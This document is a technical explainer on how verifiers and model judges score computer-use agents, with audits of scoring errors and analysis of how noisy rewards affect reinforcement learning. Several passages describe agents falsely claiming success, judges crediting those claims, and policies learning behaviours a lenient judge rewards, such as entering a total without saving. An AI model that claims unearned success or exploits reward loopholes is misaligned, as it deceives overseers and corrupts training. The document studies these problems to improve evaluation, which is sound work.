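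The small deductions come from weighted averaging. If a verifier checks 50 items of equal weight and only the headline figure is wrong, the score drops from 1 to 0.98. The 25 perfect scores occurred because no item in the verifier properly tested the falsified number.

Scale AI has a commercial interest in the subject, and the article recommends the company's own method for building graders, but the verifiers that did badly were also its own. The result applies most directly to long documents with many graded items, where one number is easy to miss. A verifier that only compares cell B14 with the correct total would catch a falsified total every time.

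Testing a verifier on the starting and finished states doesn't reveal such gaps, so Shi and colleagues recommend deliberately damaging correct answers and confirming that the score falls before using the verifier.

### Broken tasks and unstable environments

Sometimes the comparison works as written but the expected answer is wrong. One OSWorld task asks for a price calculated from a table. The answer file contains 24.93, but Epoch AI calculates 25.27, so an agent that calculates correctly fails. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of OSWorld tasks have serious errors, including wrong expected answers and checks that are too strict or too loose.

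Other tasks were sound when written but later became outdated. About 10% of OSWorld tasks depend on live websites. One required the agent to export results from speedtest.net as a data file, but the site later removed that feature. The check for another task looked for the lowest-priced hotel on TripAdvisor by following an exact path through the page's code, so any redesign of the site would break it.

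The environment can also fail during an attempt. XLANG Lab lists websites that blocked the agent as a robot, required it to solve a CAPTCHA or refused connections from its location. In one task, the agent had to paste an image at the cursor's position, and a setup script pressed the down arrow eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor was still loading, the keystrokes had no effect and the cursor stayed in the wrong place. LibreOffice once took a minute to open on newly started cloud machines.

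An agent may do everything right until it meets a blocked website. The verifier then correctly finds that the machine isn't in the required state and gives a reward of 0. The verifier's code contains no error, but this reward is not evidence about the agent's behaviour.

### An audit of 150 failures

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often a recorded failure is wrong. They selected 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model each reviewed the screenshots, actions and written reasoning of every attempt. Two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of the attempts, including all those on which the models disagreed.

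The audit found that 15.3% of the FAIL verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of cases, the agent had completed the task and the evaluator rejected the result. In another 4.7%, the task itself was broken. (The two figures add up to 15.4% only because of rounding.)

| Benchmark | What the evaluator checks | Failures audited | Evaluator errors | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its applications | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
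| WebArena | Answers, web addresses and page content | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | Records in ServiceNow, a business system | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Answers from the live web, against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

The type of error depends on the benchmark. WebArena's evaluators rejected acceptable answers, including a correct list of five book recommendations. AssistantBench's problems came from search engines that no longer worked and from CAPTCHAs. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery data. WorkArena's checks of specific database records produced no detected errors in 24 attempts, but that is too few to rule errors out.

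The OSWorld attempts came from OSWorld-Verified, which XLANG Lab released after two months of repairs. Eight of the 57 failures were still evaluator errors, in which the checks did not recognise a valid solution. This is consistent with the difficulty of listing every acceptable answer in advance.

The overall rate is approximate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the reviewers often disagreed. On the 104 attempts that all four reviewed, which include the most disputed cases, the share of verdicts each judged wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. Without screenshots, one model found 8 evaluator errors instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

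This audit covered only attempts that the evaluators had scored as failures, so it can't show false positives. An evaluator could pass every falsified document in Scale AI's test and still show no errors in an audit like this one.

The false negative rate also depends on how many successes the evaluator accepted, so the 10.7% figure does not measure it. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 attempts, and 10% of its FAIL verdicts are wrong while all its PASS verdicts are correct. If it passes 60 attempts, it rejects 4 of 64 successes, a false negative rate of about 6%. If it passes only 20, it rejects 8 of 28 successes, a rate of about 29%.

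### Why scoring again does not help

Averaging repeated scores reduces random error, but it doesn't correct most verifier errors, because the rules are fixed and produce the same wrong score each time. When Shi and colleagues scored three identical copies of a document, a program gave all three the same score, while a model judge gave them 0, 0.125 and 0.175.

More attempts by the agent don't reliably correct for a verifier's errors. If a check accepts only a 12 noon pickup, it wrongly fails every attempt that chooses another time. The error affects the same kind of behaviour each time, so training keeps receiving the same wrong signal about it.

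Unstable environments are the main exception. A slow application or a temporary block may affect one attempt and not the next, so the average over several fresh attempts is more informative than a single result. Rerunning the check on the same machine usually doesn't help because, for example, a file that the agent could not download will still be missing.

Developers need evidence from outside the verifier's own rules to find a repeated error. CUA-Gym gets some from its screenshot judge, and Dong and colleagues got it from reviewers who watched the attempts. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* suggests comparing different agents. When all of them failed a task in the same way, its developers suspected the task first, and they repeatedly found unclear specifications or overly strict comparisons. The agents' scores recovered after these were corrected. This method is much less useful for false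 positives, because a verifier that accepts a faulty result from every agent produces the same scores as an easy task.

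## How learned rewards are computed and where they err

Each task needs its own verifier, and many tasks don't have one. It would be hard to write a program that decides whether an agent chose a sensible hotel or summarised a web page well. A verifier also needs a machine to inspect, so it can't score old recordings once the machine is gone. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give these limits in *OSReward* as reasons for the growing use of vision-language models as judges. A judge needs only the instruction and some evidence of what happened, so one judge can score thousands of tasks.

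Judges differ mainly in how they get their evidence. Some read screenshots, some break the task into criteria before looking at the attempt, and some operate the machine to find evidence that the screenshots don't show.

### Judges that read screenshots

The simplest design has four steps:

1. Software collects the instruction and some of the screenshots, sometimes with the agent's actions or final reply.
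2. It sends them to a vision-language model and asks whether the attempt completed the task.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and a verdict.
4. Software converts the verdict into a reward of 1 or 0.

The choice of evidence makes a large difference to a judge's accuracy. Cui and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the same attempts at 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks several times, showing it different parts of each attempt. The attempts came from two agents, which had completed 55.9% and 22.4% of the tasks according to the benchmark's scripts. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched human labels.

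| What the judge reads | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 73.8 | 79.8 |
| Final screenshot and last two actions | 75.6 | 81.2 |
| Final screenshot and all actions | 79.8 | 82.2 |
| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7 | 86.7 |
| Last 15 screenshots and the agent's text and actions | 84.7 | 85.3 |

Showing the judge more screenshots helped with both agents. The judge that saw only the final screenshot missed 47% of the weaker agent's successes, while the one that saw the last 15 missed 21%. Adding the agent's own text helped slightly with the stronger agent and hurt with the weaker one. Cui and colleagues attribute the loss to false statements in the weaker agent's reasoning.

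Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, trained a judge called ExeVRM that reads the instruction and key frames from a video of the screen, but none of the agent's text. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 84.7% accuracy across Ubuntu, macOS, Windows and Android, and recognised 87.7% of the successful attempts. Even if a video shows the agent pressing Ctrl+S, it doesn't show the contents of the file on disk.

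### The Universal Verifier: scoring against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier around rubrics for web tasks. In one example, the agent must find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon. It earns points for identifying the right product, finding it on Amazon and taking the purchase as far as it can without making the final commitment.

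The system works through ten steps:

1. Write the rubric from the instruction alone.
2. Score every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion.
3. Select the few most relevant screenshots for each criterion.
4. Extract the evidence that each selected screenshot gives about its criterion.
5. Decide which conditional criteria apply. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, only one of the two criteria should count.
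6. Check the rubric's assumptions against the screenshots, and score the attempt from the agent's actions alone.
7. Score it again with the screenshots, which override the agent's claims.
8. Look for side effects that the user did not request, such as an extra item in the shopping cart, and deduct points for them.
9. Decide separately whether the attempt succeeded.
10. Identify where and how it failed.

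Language models tend to write poor rubrics, and Rosset and colleagues estimate that better rubrics produced about half of their improvement in agreement with people. An early version of their verifier wrote the rubric and scored the attempt in a single model call, which led to criteria that fitted whatever the agent had done. Rubrics also commonly added requirements that weren't in the task. For example, one task was to find a live music event and songs by the artists, but the rubric also required ticket information and web links.

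An agent could also lose points several times for a single mistake. In one task, the agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest last name. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The final system deducts points for the wrong choice but not for then reporting Timberlake's net worth, because that step was reasonable given the earlier mistake.

The rubric produces a process reward between 0 and 1. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of criteria that apply, the score is

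$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points available}_i}$$

Step 9 produces an outcome reward of 0 or 1. This can differ from the process score when something outside the agent's control blocks the task. For example, an agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page and has no password can get full marks for process and 0 for outcome.

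For a typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria, the system made 65 model calls, 47 of them to score the relevance of each screenshot. Many of these calls can run at the same time.

### Fewer false positives, but many false negatives

Rosset and colleagues tested outcome verdicts on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled one set of 140 attempts, and annotators from Browserbase, an outside company, labelled the other set of 106. For comparison, the researchers ran two older judges for web tasks. WebVoyager's judge reads up to 30 screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge selects the most relevant screenshots and reads them with the full list of actions. The table gives error rates in percent.

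| Judge | Model | False positives, 140 set | False negatives, 140 set | False positives, 106 set | False negatives, 106 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45 | 24 | 60 | 12 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10 | 44 | 28 | 18 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22 | 33 | 40 | 12 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7 | 57 | 26 | 29 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1 | 32 | 8 | 31 |

The Universal Verifier rarely marks a failed attempt as a success, but it rejects almost a third of the successful ones. Giving WebVoyager's judge a newer, stronger model had a similar effect, making it stricter as well as more accurate. On the 140 attempts, its false positive rate fell from 45% to 10%, while its false negative rate rose from 24% to 44%.

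Rosset and colleagues conclude that their system's advantage comes from its design rather than its model. Results on the 140 attempts support this, because the Universal Verifier has fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than either older judge running on the same GPT-5.2. But the researchers also used these attempts to develop the system, so its prompts may fit them unusually well. On the 106 attempts, the Universal Verifier has far fewer false positives than WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2, but more false negatives.

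Even a false positive rate of 8% can matter when most attempts fail. The published rates imply that about 17 of the 106 attempts succeeded. The Universal Verifier would have marked about 12 of those 17 as successful, along with about 7 of the 89 failures, so more than a third of the attempts it marked as successful were failures.

The human labels are uncertain too. The two Browserbase annotators disagreed about the outcome of 22 of the 106 attempts. Their Cohen's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.57, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The Universal Verifier had a kappa of 0.58 against the combined labels, so it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

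The annotators then read the system's reasoning and could revise their verdicts. They changed 34 (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure, in agreement with the system. Some of these changes clearly corrected for agent mistakes that the annotators had missed. In one case, the agent had applied the right filters for a used Porsche but overlooked a cheaper car in the results. Reading a confident explanation may also sway people, and the experiment can't separate that effect from real corrections.

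### Judges that inspect the machine

Cui and colleagues' judge, VAGEN, starts from the final screenshot and a summary of the attempt. A separate model writes the summary, keeping the agent's actions and observations but removing its plans and interpretations. If this is not enough evidence, VAGEN checks earlier screenshots and then, if necessary, the live machine. Once it has enough evidence, it returns a verdict with low, medium or high confidence.

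On the attempts from the earlier screenshot comparison, VAGEN matched human labels 92.9% of the time for the stronger agent and 93.4% for the weaker one. Cui and colleagues then tested VAGEN with different tools removed, measuring agreement with the benchmark's scripts instead of human labels. For the stronger agent, agreement was 83.1% with all tools, 82.0% without shell commands and Python, 79.4% without mouse and keyboard control, and 78.5% without any access to the live machine. Mouse and keyboard control, which lets VAGEN open menus and documents, therefore contributed more than running code.

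The researchers then trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small computer-use agent, on about 6,000 synthetic tasks with rewards from different judges. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN and to 30.5% with the next-best judge, which also inspects the machine. The comparison included only learned rewards, so it doesn't show how VAGEN compares with a verifier.

### VeriCUA: learning what to check

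VAGEN relies on a prompted model to choose its checks. *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification* (October 2026) describes a judge that learns this choice through reinforcement learning. (Sun and colleagues gave the same name to a different system, the one that can open files and query databases.)

VeriCUA consists of two models. The Judge decides what to check and gives the verdict, and the Probe operates the live machine. For the workbook task, they would work like this:

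1. The Judge reads the instruction, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots. It writes three to five checks, such as "B14 contains the correct total" and "the file on disk contains the change".
2. It marks each check as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If all are satisfied, the verdict is success. If any is violated, the verdict is failure.
3. If no check is violated but some are unresolved, the Probe receives the unresolved ones and operates the machine for up to 15 steps. Its instructions forbid it to save, edit or delete anything.
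4. The Probe returns screenshots and an updated status for each check. The Judge then gives a verdict or asks for one more round.

If the Judge is still undecided after two rounds, the agent gets a reward of 0.

A check that specifies where to look can save the Probe a long search. One task required the agent to disable Presenter Console, a feature of LibreOffice's presentation program, and the recorded screenshots did not show the setting. The trained Judge's check directed the Probe to Tools and then Options, where it found the setting in two steps. When a check named only the condition, the Probe took nine steps and did not find the setting.

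Group-relative methods compare several attempts from the same starting state. This works for training an agent, but the Judge starts from whatever state the agent left behind. Repeating the agent's actions may not recreate that state, and inspecting it may change it. Training therefore has the Judge inspect each state once and compares its reward with those for other states in the same batch.

The Judge first learned to imitate about 1,270 successful verifications by a larger model, Kimi-K2.6. It then practised on attempts at 280 OSWorld tasks, with the benchmark's evaluators deciding whether its verdicts were correct:

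| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These numbers determine when using the Probe is worthwhile. Let $q$ be the probability that the Judge is right if it decides now, and $r$ the probability that it is right after using the Probe. If we ignore unresolved verdicts, the expected rewards are

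$$q - 0.7(1-q) = 1.7q - 0.7 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.7r - 0.3(1-r) = r - 0.3$$

Deciding immediately is better when $q > (r + 0.4)/1.7$. For example, if the Probe would bring the Judge to 90% accuracy, the Judge should skip the Probe only when it is already at least 76% likely to be right.

The researchers measured agreement with the results of the benchmarks' own executable evaluators. They used 414 attempts from OSWorld, 100 from the phone benchmark MobileWorld, and 100 from WebArena-Verified. Every judge in the table used the same two-part procedure and the same Probe on each benchmark. The figures are percentages.

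| Judge | OSWorld | MobileWorld | WebArena-Verified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.88 | 64.00 | 58.50 | 68.13 |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.85 | 74.00 | 59.00 | 69.62 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | 73.73 | 73.50 | 61.50 | 69.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 82.00 | 77.50 | 62.75 | 74.08 |

The three prompted judges in the table averaged between 68% and 70% despite large differences in size, and training raised the smallest, Qwen3-VL-4B, to 74.08%. Smaller models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters averaged only 50.51% and 62.16% when prompted, and training raised them to 71.62% and 70.78%. On OSWorld, the trained Qwen3-VL-4B only matched the much larger GPT-5.4. Its lead in the average comes mostly from MobileWorld, on which it had not trained. On WebArena-Verified, training added 1.25 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from chance with 100 attempts,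 and more than a third of its verdicts still differed from the evaluators'.

The test also left out some difficult cases because the researchers repeated every attempt six times and kept only those with the same outcome each time.

### Training an agent on VeriCUA's verdicts

The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter agent with each of three learned rewards to test whether a better judge produces a better agent. The rewards came from the screenshot judge used in ZeroGUI, VeriCUA with a prompted Judge, and VeriCUA with a trained Judge. The agent trained on 206 single-application OSWorld tasks, and the final test added 74 multi-application tasks.

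Pass@4, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in four attempts, rose from 43.93% before this training to 47.14% with the trained Judge. The task counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Reward | Pass@4, all tasks | Solved, all 280 | Solved, 206 single-application | Solved, 74 multi-application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial agent) | 43.93% | 123 | 110 | 13 |
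| ZeroGUI's judge | 45.36% | 127 | 112 | 15 |
| VeriCUA, prompted | 45.71% | 128 | 113 | 15 |
| VeriCUA, trained | 47.14% | 132 | 115 | 17 |

The agent solved nine more tasks than it did initially and four more than it did with the prompted Judge. Differences this small could change in a repeat of the training. The multi-application tasks were new to the agent, but the Judge may have seen them before, because it had trained on 280 OSWorld tasks, the same number as in this test.

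All three rewards came from judges, although OSWorld has a programmatic evaluator for every one of these tasks and the researchers used those evaluators to score the final agents. A fourth training run with the evaluators as the reward could have shown how much an agent loses by learning from a judge. Without that run, the experiment only shows how the three judges rank against each other.

In the training logs, the trained Judge agreed with the evaluators on 81.4% of attempts, compared with 77.8% for the prompted Judge. Its false negative rate was 4.6%, down from 10.0%. The researchers don't give a false positive rate, but we can work out a lower limit. The Judge disagreed with the evaluators on 18.6% of all attempts but only 4.6% of successes, so its error rate on failures must have been higher than 18.6%. Even allowing for a few unresolved verdicts, training rewarded more than 18% of failed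 attempts, if the evaluators were right.

### Evidence that the judge never sees

VeriCUA's results on OSWorld indicate that access to the machine helps a judge assess state that screenshots don't show. The trained Judge agreed with the evaluators on 74.09% of attempts without the Probe and on 82.00% when it could use the Probe twice.

Access to more evidence doesn't help if the judge fails to detect when it is needed. During agent training, the trained Judge tried to use the Probe on only 4.28% of attempts. It therefore based most of its verdicts on the agent's actions and the latest screenshots.

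Judges can also miss evidence in the screenshots. They can process only a limited number of images, so developers often keep just the last few, which may omit the moment when the agent chose the wrong product. If the judge receives every screenshot, the important one may be hard to find among dozens. Cui and colleagues found that a judge that read the whole record became less accurate as agents took more steps, while VAGEN's accuracy stayed stable. The Universal Verifier's relevance scores can also help by picking out an early screenshot that matters for only one criterion.

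The software that prepares work for a judge sometimes removes evidence the judge needs. Shi and colleagues gave Scale AI's judge a financial memo they knew was perfect, and it scored 0.5. The software had extracted the memo's text and tables but left out its charts. The judge still gave full credit for the chart items, while stating that it "cannot verify specific data from rendered text". After the developers added a vision model to read the charts, the memo scored 0.98. The new version also detected that another model had drawn a loss as a gain, and it cut that memo's score to 0.35.

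The judge gave credit for items it could not see, yet scored the memo too low overall. A developer who looked only at the total score would have thought the judge was too strict and might have made it more lenient, which would have increased the unearned credit.

### Taking the agent's word for it

Agents often end an attempt by claiming to have completed the task. *OSReward* tested how well judges resist such claims. It collected 1,019 attempts by agents from four model families on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each attempt independently, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The process took about 800 hours.

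The researchers then tested 27 judges. The most common problem was the false success, in which the agent says it has completed the task but has failed. Judges accepted false successes far more often than they rejected real ones, and they relied more on the agent's account than on the screen. These errors are especially troublesome for training because an agent can convincingly claim success without doing any of the work.

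Developers have tried several ways to make judges less likely to accept an agent's unsupported claims. VeriCUA's prompt tells the Judge not to treat words such as "Done" or "saved" in the action history as evidence. The Universal Verifier scores each criterion once from the agent's actions and once with the screenshots, and treats a difference between the scores as a possible sign of a false claim. In one attempt, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a standard score by 6.2%, although the page on its screen showed 2.8%.

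People make this mistake too. One Browserbase annotator accepted an agent's list of services at UPS locations because the services sounded typical of UPS, although none of the screenshots showed them.

### Lenient judges and strict ones

Judges tend to be lenient, and the false successes in *OSReward* are one example. Some benchmarks use such judges for their official scores, which can inflate published results. On WebVoyager's tasks, the benchmark's own judge gave a GPT-5 agent a success rate of 90.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 71.0%. For the weaker Fara-7B, the figures were 74.6% and 37.9%. Part of the gap arises because the Universal Verifier rejects many real successes.

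Judges err most often on hard cases. *OSReward* tested judges on 284 difficult attempts, mostly ones on which human annotators had disagreed. The best judge was right on fewer than 70% of them, and the average judge on 52%, barely better than chance. This selection partly explains the low scores, but agents in training will also produce borderline cases.

The most reliable judges in this test, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, cost too much for the millions of verdicts that training can require. The researchers built a dataset of about 100,000 judgments and used it to train two open models, called OS-Shepherd. The second stage of training targeted false successes. These models came closest to the reliable judges' accuracy, at one-sixtieth to one-thirtieth of the cost.

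A grader's strictness is separate from its overall accuracy. Dücker and colleagues distinguish over-acceptance, where the grader credits a criterion that people marked as unmet, from over-rejection, where it denies credit for one they marked as met. They ran their grader, Gandalf, with two models on the 2,464 investment-banking criteria. The rates below are calculated from their published counts.

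| Model inside Gandalf | F1 for finding unmet criteria | Over-accepted, of 831 unmet | Over-rejected, of 1,633 met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | 115 (14%) | 111 (7%) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.849 | 22 (3%) | 266 (16%) |

The two versions' F1 scores are too close to establish that they really differ. Yet one version wrongly credited five times as many unmet criteria as the other, while wrongly rejecting fewer than half as many met ones. Written instructions can also change how strictly criteria are judged. Guidance about banking conventions made Gandalf mark criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often, with no clear change in F1.

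Dücker and colleagues expect that over-acceptance can reinforce bad work, while over-rejection may slow learning without rewarding failure. They did not train an agent to test this.

### Mistakes in judgment and changing verdicts

A judge can make mistakes even when it has all the evidence. *CUARewardBench* (2025), from the Youtu-Agent Team, tests judges on 272 human-labelled OSWorld attempts. The paper attributes 35.8% of the 53 errors it analyses to faulty reasoning and 30.2% to misunderstanding an image. In its tests, general vision-language models were better judges than models specialised in using computers.

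A judge can also give different verdicts on the same attempt, because language models usually sample their words randomly from a probability distribution. Developers can reduce this inconsistency by combining several verdicts. The Universal Verifier can run its last scoring steps several times and take the median process score and the majority outcome. Cui and colleagues improved VAGEN's accuracy by taking a majority vote over repeated inspections, during which VAGEN was instructed not to change anything on the machine.

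Voting helps only if the mistakes differ. If each of three verdicts has a 20% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If all three are wrong on the same attempts, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time. The shared leniency of the judges in *OSReward* is closer to the second case, so adding more judges may not remove it.

*CUARewardBench* proposes a stricter rule that requires several combinations of models and prompts to agree unanimously. Under this rule, 89.8% of the attempts judged successful were successful, and 93.3% of those judged failures were failures. The drawback is that some attempts get no unanimous verdict.

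### Human labels and executable outcomes

All these error rates depend on whether the study treats human labels or the results of evaluator scripts as correct. Cui and colleagues used both to check VAGEN's verdicts on the stronger agent's attempts. The last two columns are calculated from their published precision and recall.

| VAGEN compared with | Agreement | Failures it credited | False positive rate |
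|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified scripts | 83.1% | About 50 | About 31% |
| Human labels | 92.9% | About 14 | About 12% |

The verdicts were identical in both rows. The rows differ because the scripts had rejected attempts that people considered successful. Two annotators reviewed the attempts the scripts had failed and found 37 and 35 such cases, 34 of them in common. In one, the agent had to name a photo after Mount Hua and called it "Mount Huashan.jpg", which was not among the names the script accepted. In another, the agent changed Chrome's language to Korean with shell commands instead of the settings menu.

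The annotators found no errors among the attempts that the scripts passed. But people who review recordings can miss hidden state, as judges do, so this doesn't prove that all of those attempts succeeded.

Human labels also depend on the rules that annotators follow. In *OSReward*, a correct answer counts as a failure if the agent guessed it instead of finding or checking it on the machine. A script that only compares the answer with a reference would pass it. *CUARewardBench* counts harmful side effects as failures, even when the agent made the requested change. Under their own rules, Rosset and colleagues rejected eight of 30 attempts that annotators for AgentRewardBench had labelled as successes.

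The choice of labels matters even more when developers train a judge on them. VeriCUA's Judge loses reward whenever it disagrees with an OSWorld evaluator. If the evaluator wrongly rejects "Mount Huashan.jpg", training penalises the Judge for accepting it and may teach it the same mistake. The Judge's 74.08% agreement measures how well it reproduces the evaluators' verdicts, including the wrong ones. The Universal Verifier's error rates measure disagreement with people on different tasks, so we can't use the two sets of figures to decide which system is the better judge.

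## What reward errors do to training

A 10% false positive rate may barely harm the agent or may ruin the training run, depending mostly on whether the errors are random or follow a pattern the agent can learn. Random errors are the simpler case, because a single number summarises how much useful signal remains in the reward.

### The simplest model

Let $S$ be 1 if an attempt truly succeeded and 0 if it failed, and let $R$ be the reward it received. Write $f$ for the false positive rate and $m$ for the false negative rate. Suppose that errors depend only on true success, so every failed attempt has the same chance $f$ of earning a 1. The expected reward is then $f$ for a failure and $1-m$ for a success, or in one formula

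$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S] = f + J\,S, \qquad J = 1 - m - f$$

Youden's index, $J$, is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect reward and 0 for one assigned by coin toss. It is negative if the reward credits failures at a higher rate than successes.

If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, the mean reward of a large group is $f + Jp$. Subtracting it leaves, on average,

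$$J(1-p) \ \text{ for a success}, \qquad -Jp \ \text{ for a failure}$$

A perfect reward would give $1-p$ and $-p$. The constant $f$ cancels out, and $J$ multiplies both values. With $J = 0.5$, the average training update still points in the right direction but is half as large.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes this. Let $q = f + Jp$ be the mean reward. A pass-or-fail reward with mean $q$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the gap between the average advantage of a success and that of a failure becomes

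$$\frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this expression. The false positive rate now matters again, because it affects $q$.

Consider two rewards with the same $J$ of 0.6, used on an agent that succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts. The strict reward accepts 60% of successes and no failures. The lenient reward accepts every success but also 40% of failures.

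| | Strict reward | Lenient reward |
|---|---|---|
| Successes rewarded | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Failures rewarded | 0 of 90 | 36 of 90 |
| Share of rewarded attempts that succeeded | 100% | 22% |
| Average reward minus mean, for a success | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average reward minus mean, for a failure | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Gap after dividing by the standard deviation | 2.53 | 1.20 |

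Before the division, the two rewards produce equally large updates on average, even though 36 of the 46 attempts that the lenient one reinforces are failures. The lenient reward also gives a 0 to the other 54 failures, which largely cancels the effect of reinforcing those 36 over many attempts. But its variance is 4.4 times that of the strict reward, so averaging out the noise takes roughly 4.4 times as many attempts.

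The division then roughly doubles the strict reward's relative push. The strict reward has this advantage only when the agent is weak. At a 50% success rate the two gaps are equal, and at 90% the figures in the last row are reversed.

The strict reward also loses more training signal when groups are small. With groups of eight, it gives no reward at all to 61% of groups, which therefore provide no signal, while the lenient reward gives equal rewards in only about 1% of groups. After accounting for these groups, the gaps are about 1.47 for the strict reward and 1.12 for the lenient one, so the strict reward still leads, but by less. The Universal Verifier resembles the strict reward, with a $J$ of 0.61 on the attempts that outside annotators labelled.

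### Random errors mostly slow learning

Rad and colleagues' model predicts that training with any reward that has a positive $J$ eventually reaches the same success rate as training with a perfect reward, but more slowly. The model also predicts that the policy drifts when $J = 0$ and unlearns the task when $J$ is negative.

They tested this on Python programming by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, in groups of eight attempts. They ran each program against its tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They repeated each setting five times and measured the share of 594 other problems that the model solved on its first try, which was about 12.8% before training.

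| False positive rate | False negative rate | $J$ | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction at $J = 0$ is clear. Of the two settings with $J = 0.3$, the one with false positives did worse. The standard deviation explains this at least in part, since the model began with a low success rate, where a strict reward has the larger gap. Rad and colleagues instead connect the result to their formula for the end of training, but that formula favours a reward without false negatives, which is the opposite of what happened. An agent that already solves most of its tasks might therefore do better with the lenient reward, but this experiment never reached success rates that high.

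"Rate, not fate" also assumes unlimited training and no penalty for drifting from a reference model. All the noisy runs ended below the clean one after 1,410 steps. With a drift penalty, the final success rate in the model's equations depends on $J$, so longer training can't fully close the gap.

Other experiments support the model only in part. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of reward errors, mostly in mathematics and code. In one study, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed with only 30% flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

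### False positives in a computer-use agent

Experiments on reward errors in mathematics and code score a single written answer, and researchers usually add the errors themselves. Yang and colleagues provide evidence from desktop use with ZeroGUI, a system in which GPT-4o writes practice tasks from screenshots and a smaller vision-language model judges the attempts.

The judge is designed to avoid false positives. It receives every screenshot, since some successes are visible only as a change from an earlier screen, but not the agent's own text, which may contain false claims of success. The judge returns four separate verdicts, and the software gives a reward of 1 only if all four are positive.

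The researchers tested these choices by training an agent with each version of the judge on tasks in Chrome, the email program Thunderbird and the media player VLC. They also labelled a sample of attempts by hand. The figures are percentages.

| What the judge reads | Precision | Recall | Agent's success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's text | 44.3 | 74.5 | 24.0 |
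| All screenshots | 53.7 | 61.7 | 25.6 |
| All screenshots, with four unanimous verdicts | 61.5 | 51.1 | 27.2 |

The agent did best with the judge that missed almost half of the successes. Yang and colleagues suggest that a positive reward gives the policy something specific to repeat, while a zero reward only rules out one of many possibilities. The gaps are small and come from one group of applications, so they are only suggestive.

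$J$ alone may not predict this ranking. Whether it does depends on how many attempts in the labelled sample failed, which the paper doesn't give. If 20% had succeeded, $J$ would be 0.51 for the judge that reads the agent's text and 0.43 for the voting judge, which is the wrong order. Dividing by the standard deviation, as ZeroGUI does, gives 1.08 and 1.16, which is the right order, though the difference is slight.

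False positives may also have made the agent overconfident. The full training raised its success rate on the feasible OSWorld tasks from 11.3% to 15.8%, partly through practice on the test tasks with the judge's rewards. But the published figures imply that afterwards it recognised only about 21 of the 30 impossible tasks as impossible, down from 27. The researchers say the likely causes are the judge's limited knowledge of what the software can do and false positives that reward the agent for claiming success.

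### Errors that the policy can learn to produce

The simple model assumes that every failed attempt has the same chance of a false positive. Real rewards seldom behave like this. Suppose a judge credits every workbook attempt whose last screenshot shows the right total, and the policy starts out as follows:

| Behaviour | True result | Reward | Share before training | Possible share after training |
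|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the total and saves | Success | 1 | 10% | 33% |
| Enters the total and doesn't save | Failure | 1 | 20% | 67% |
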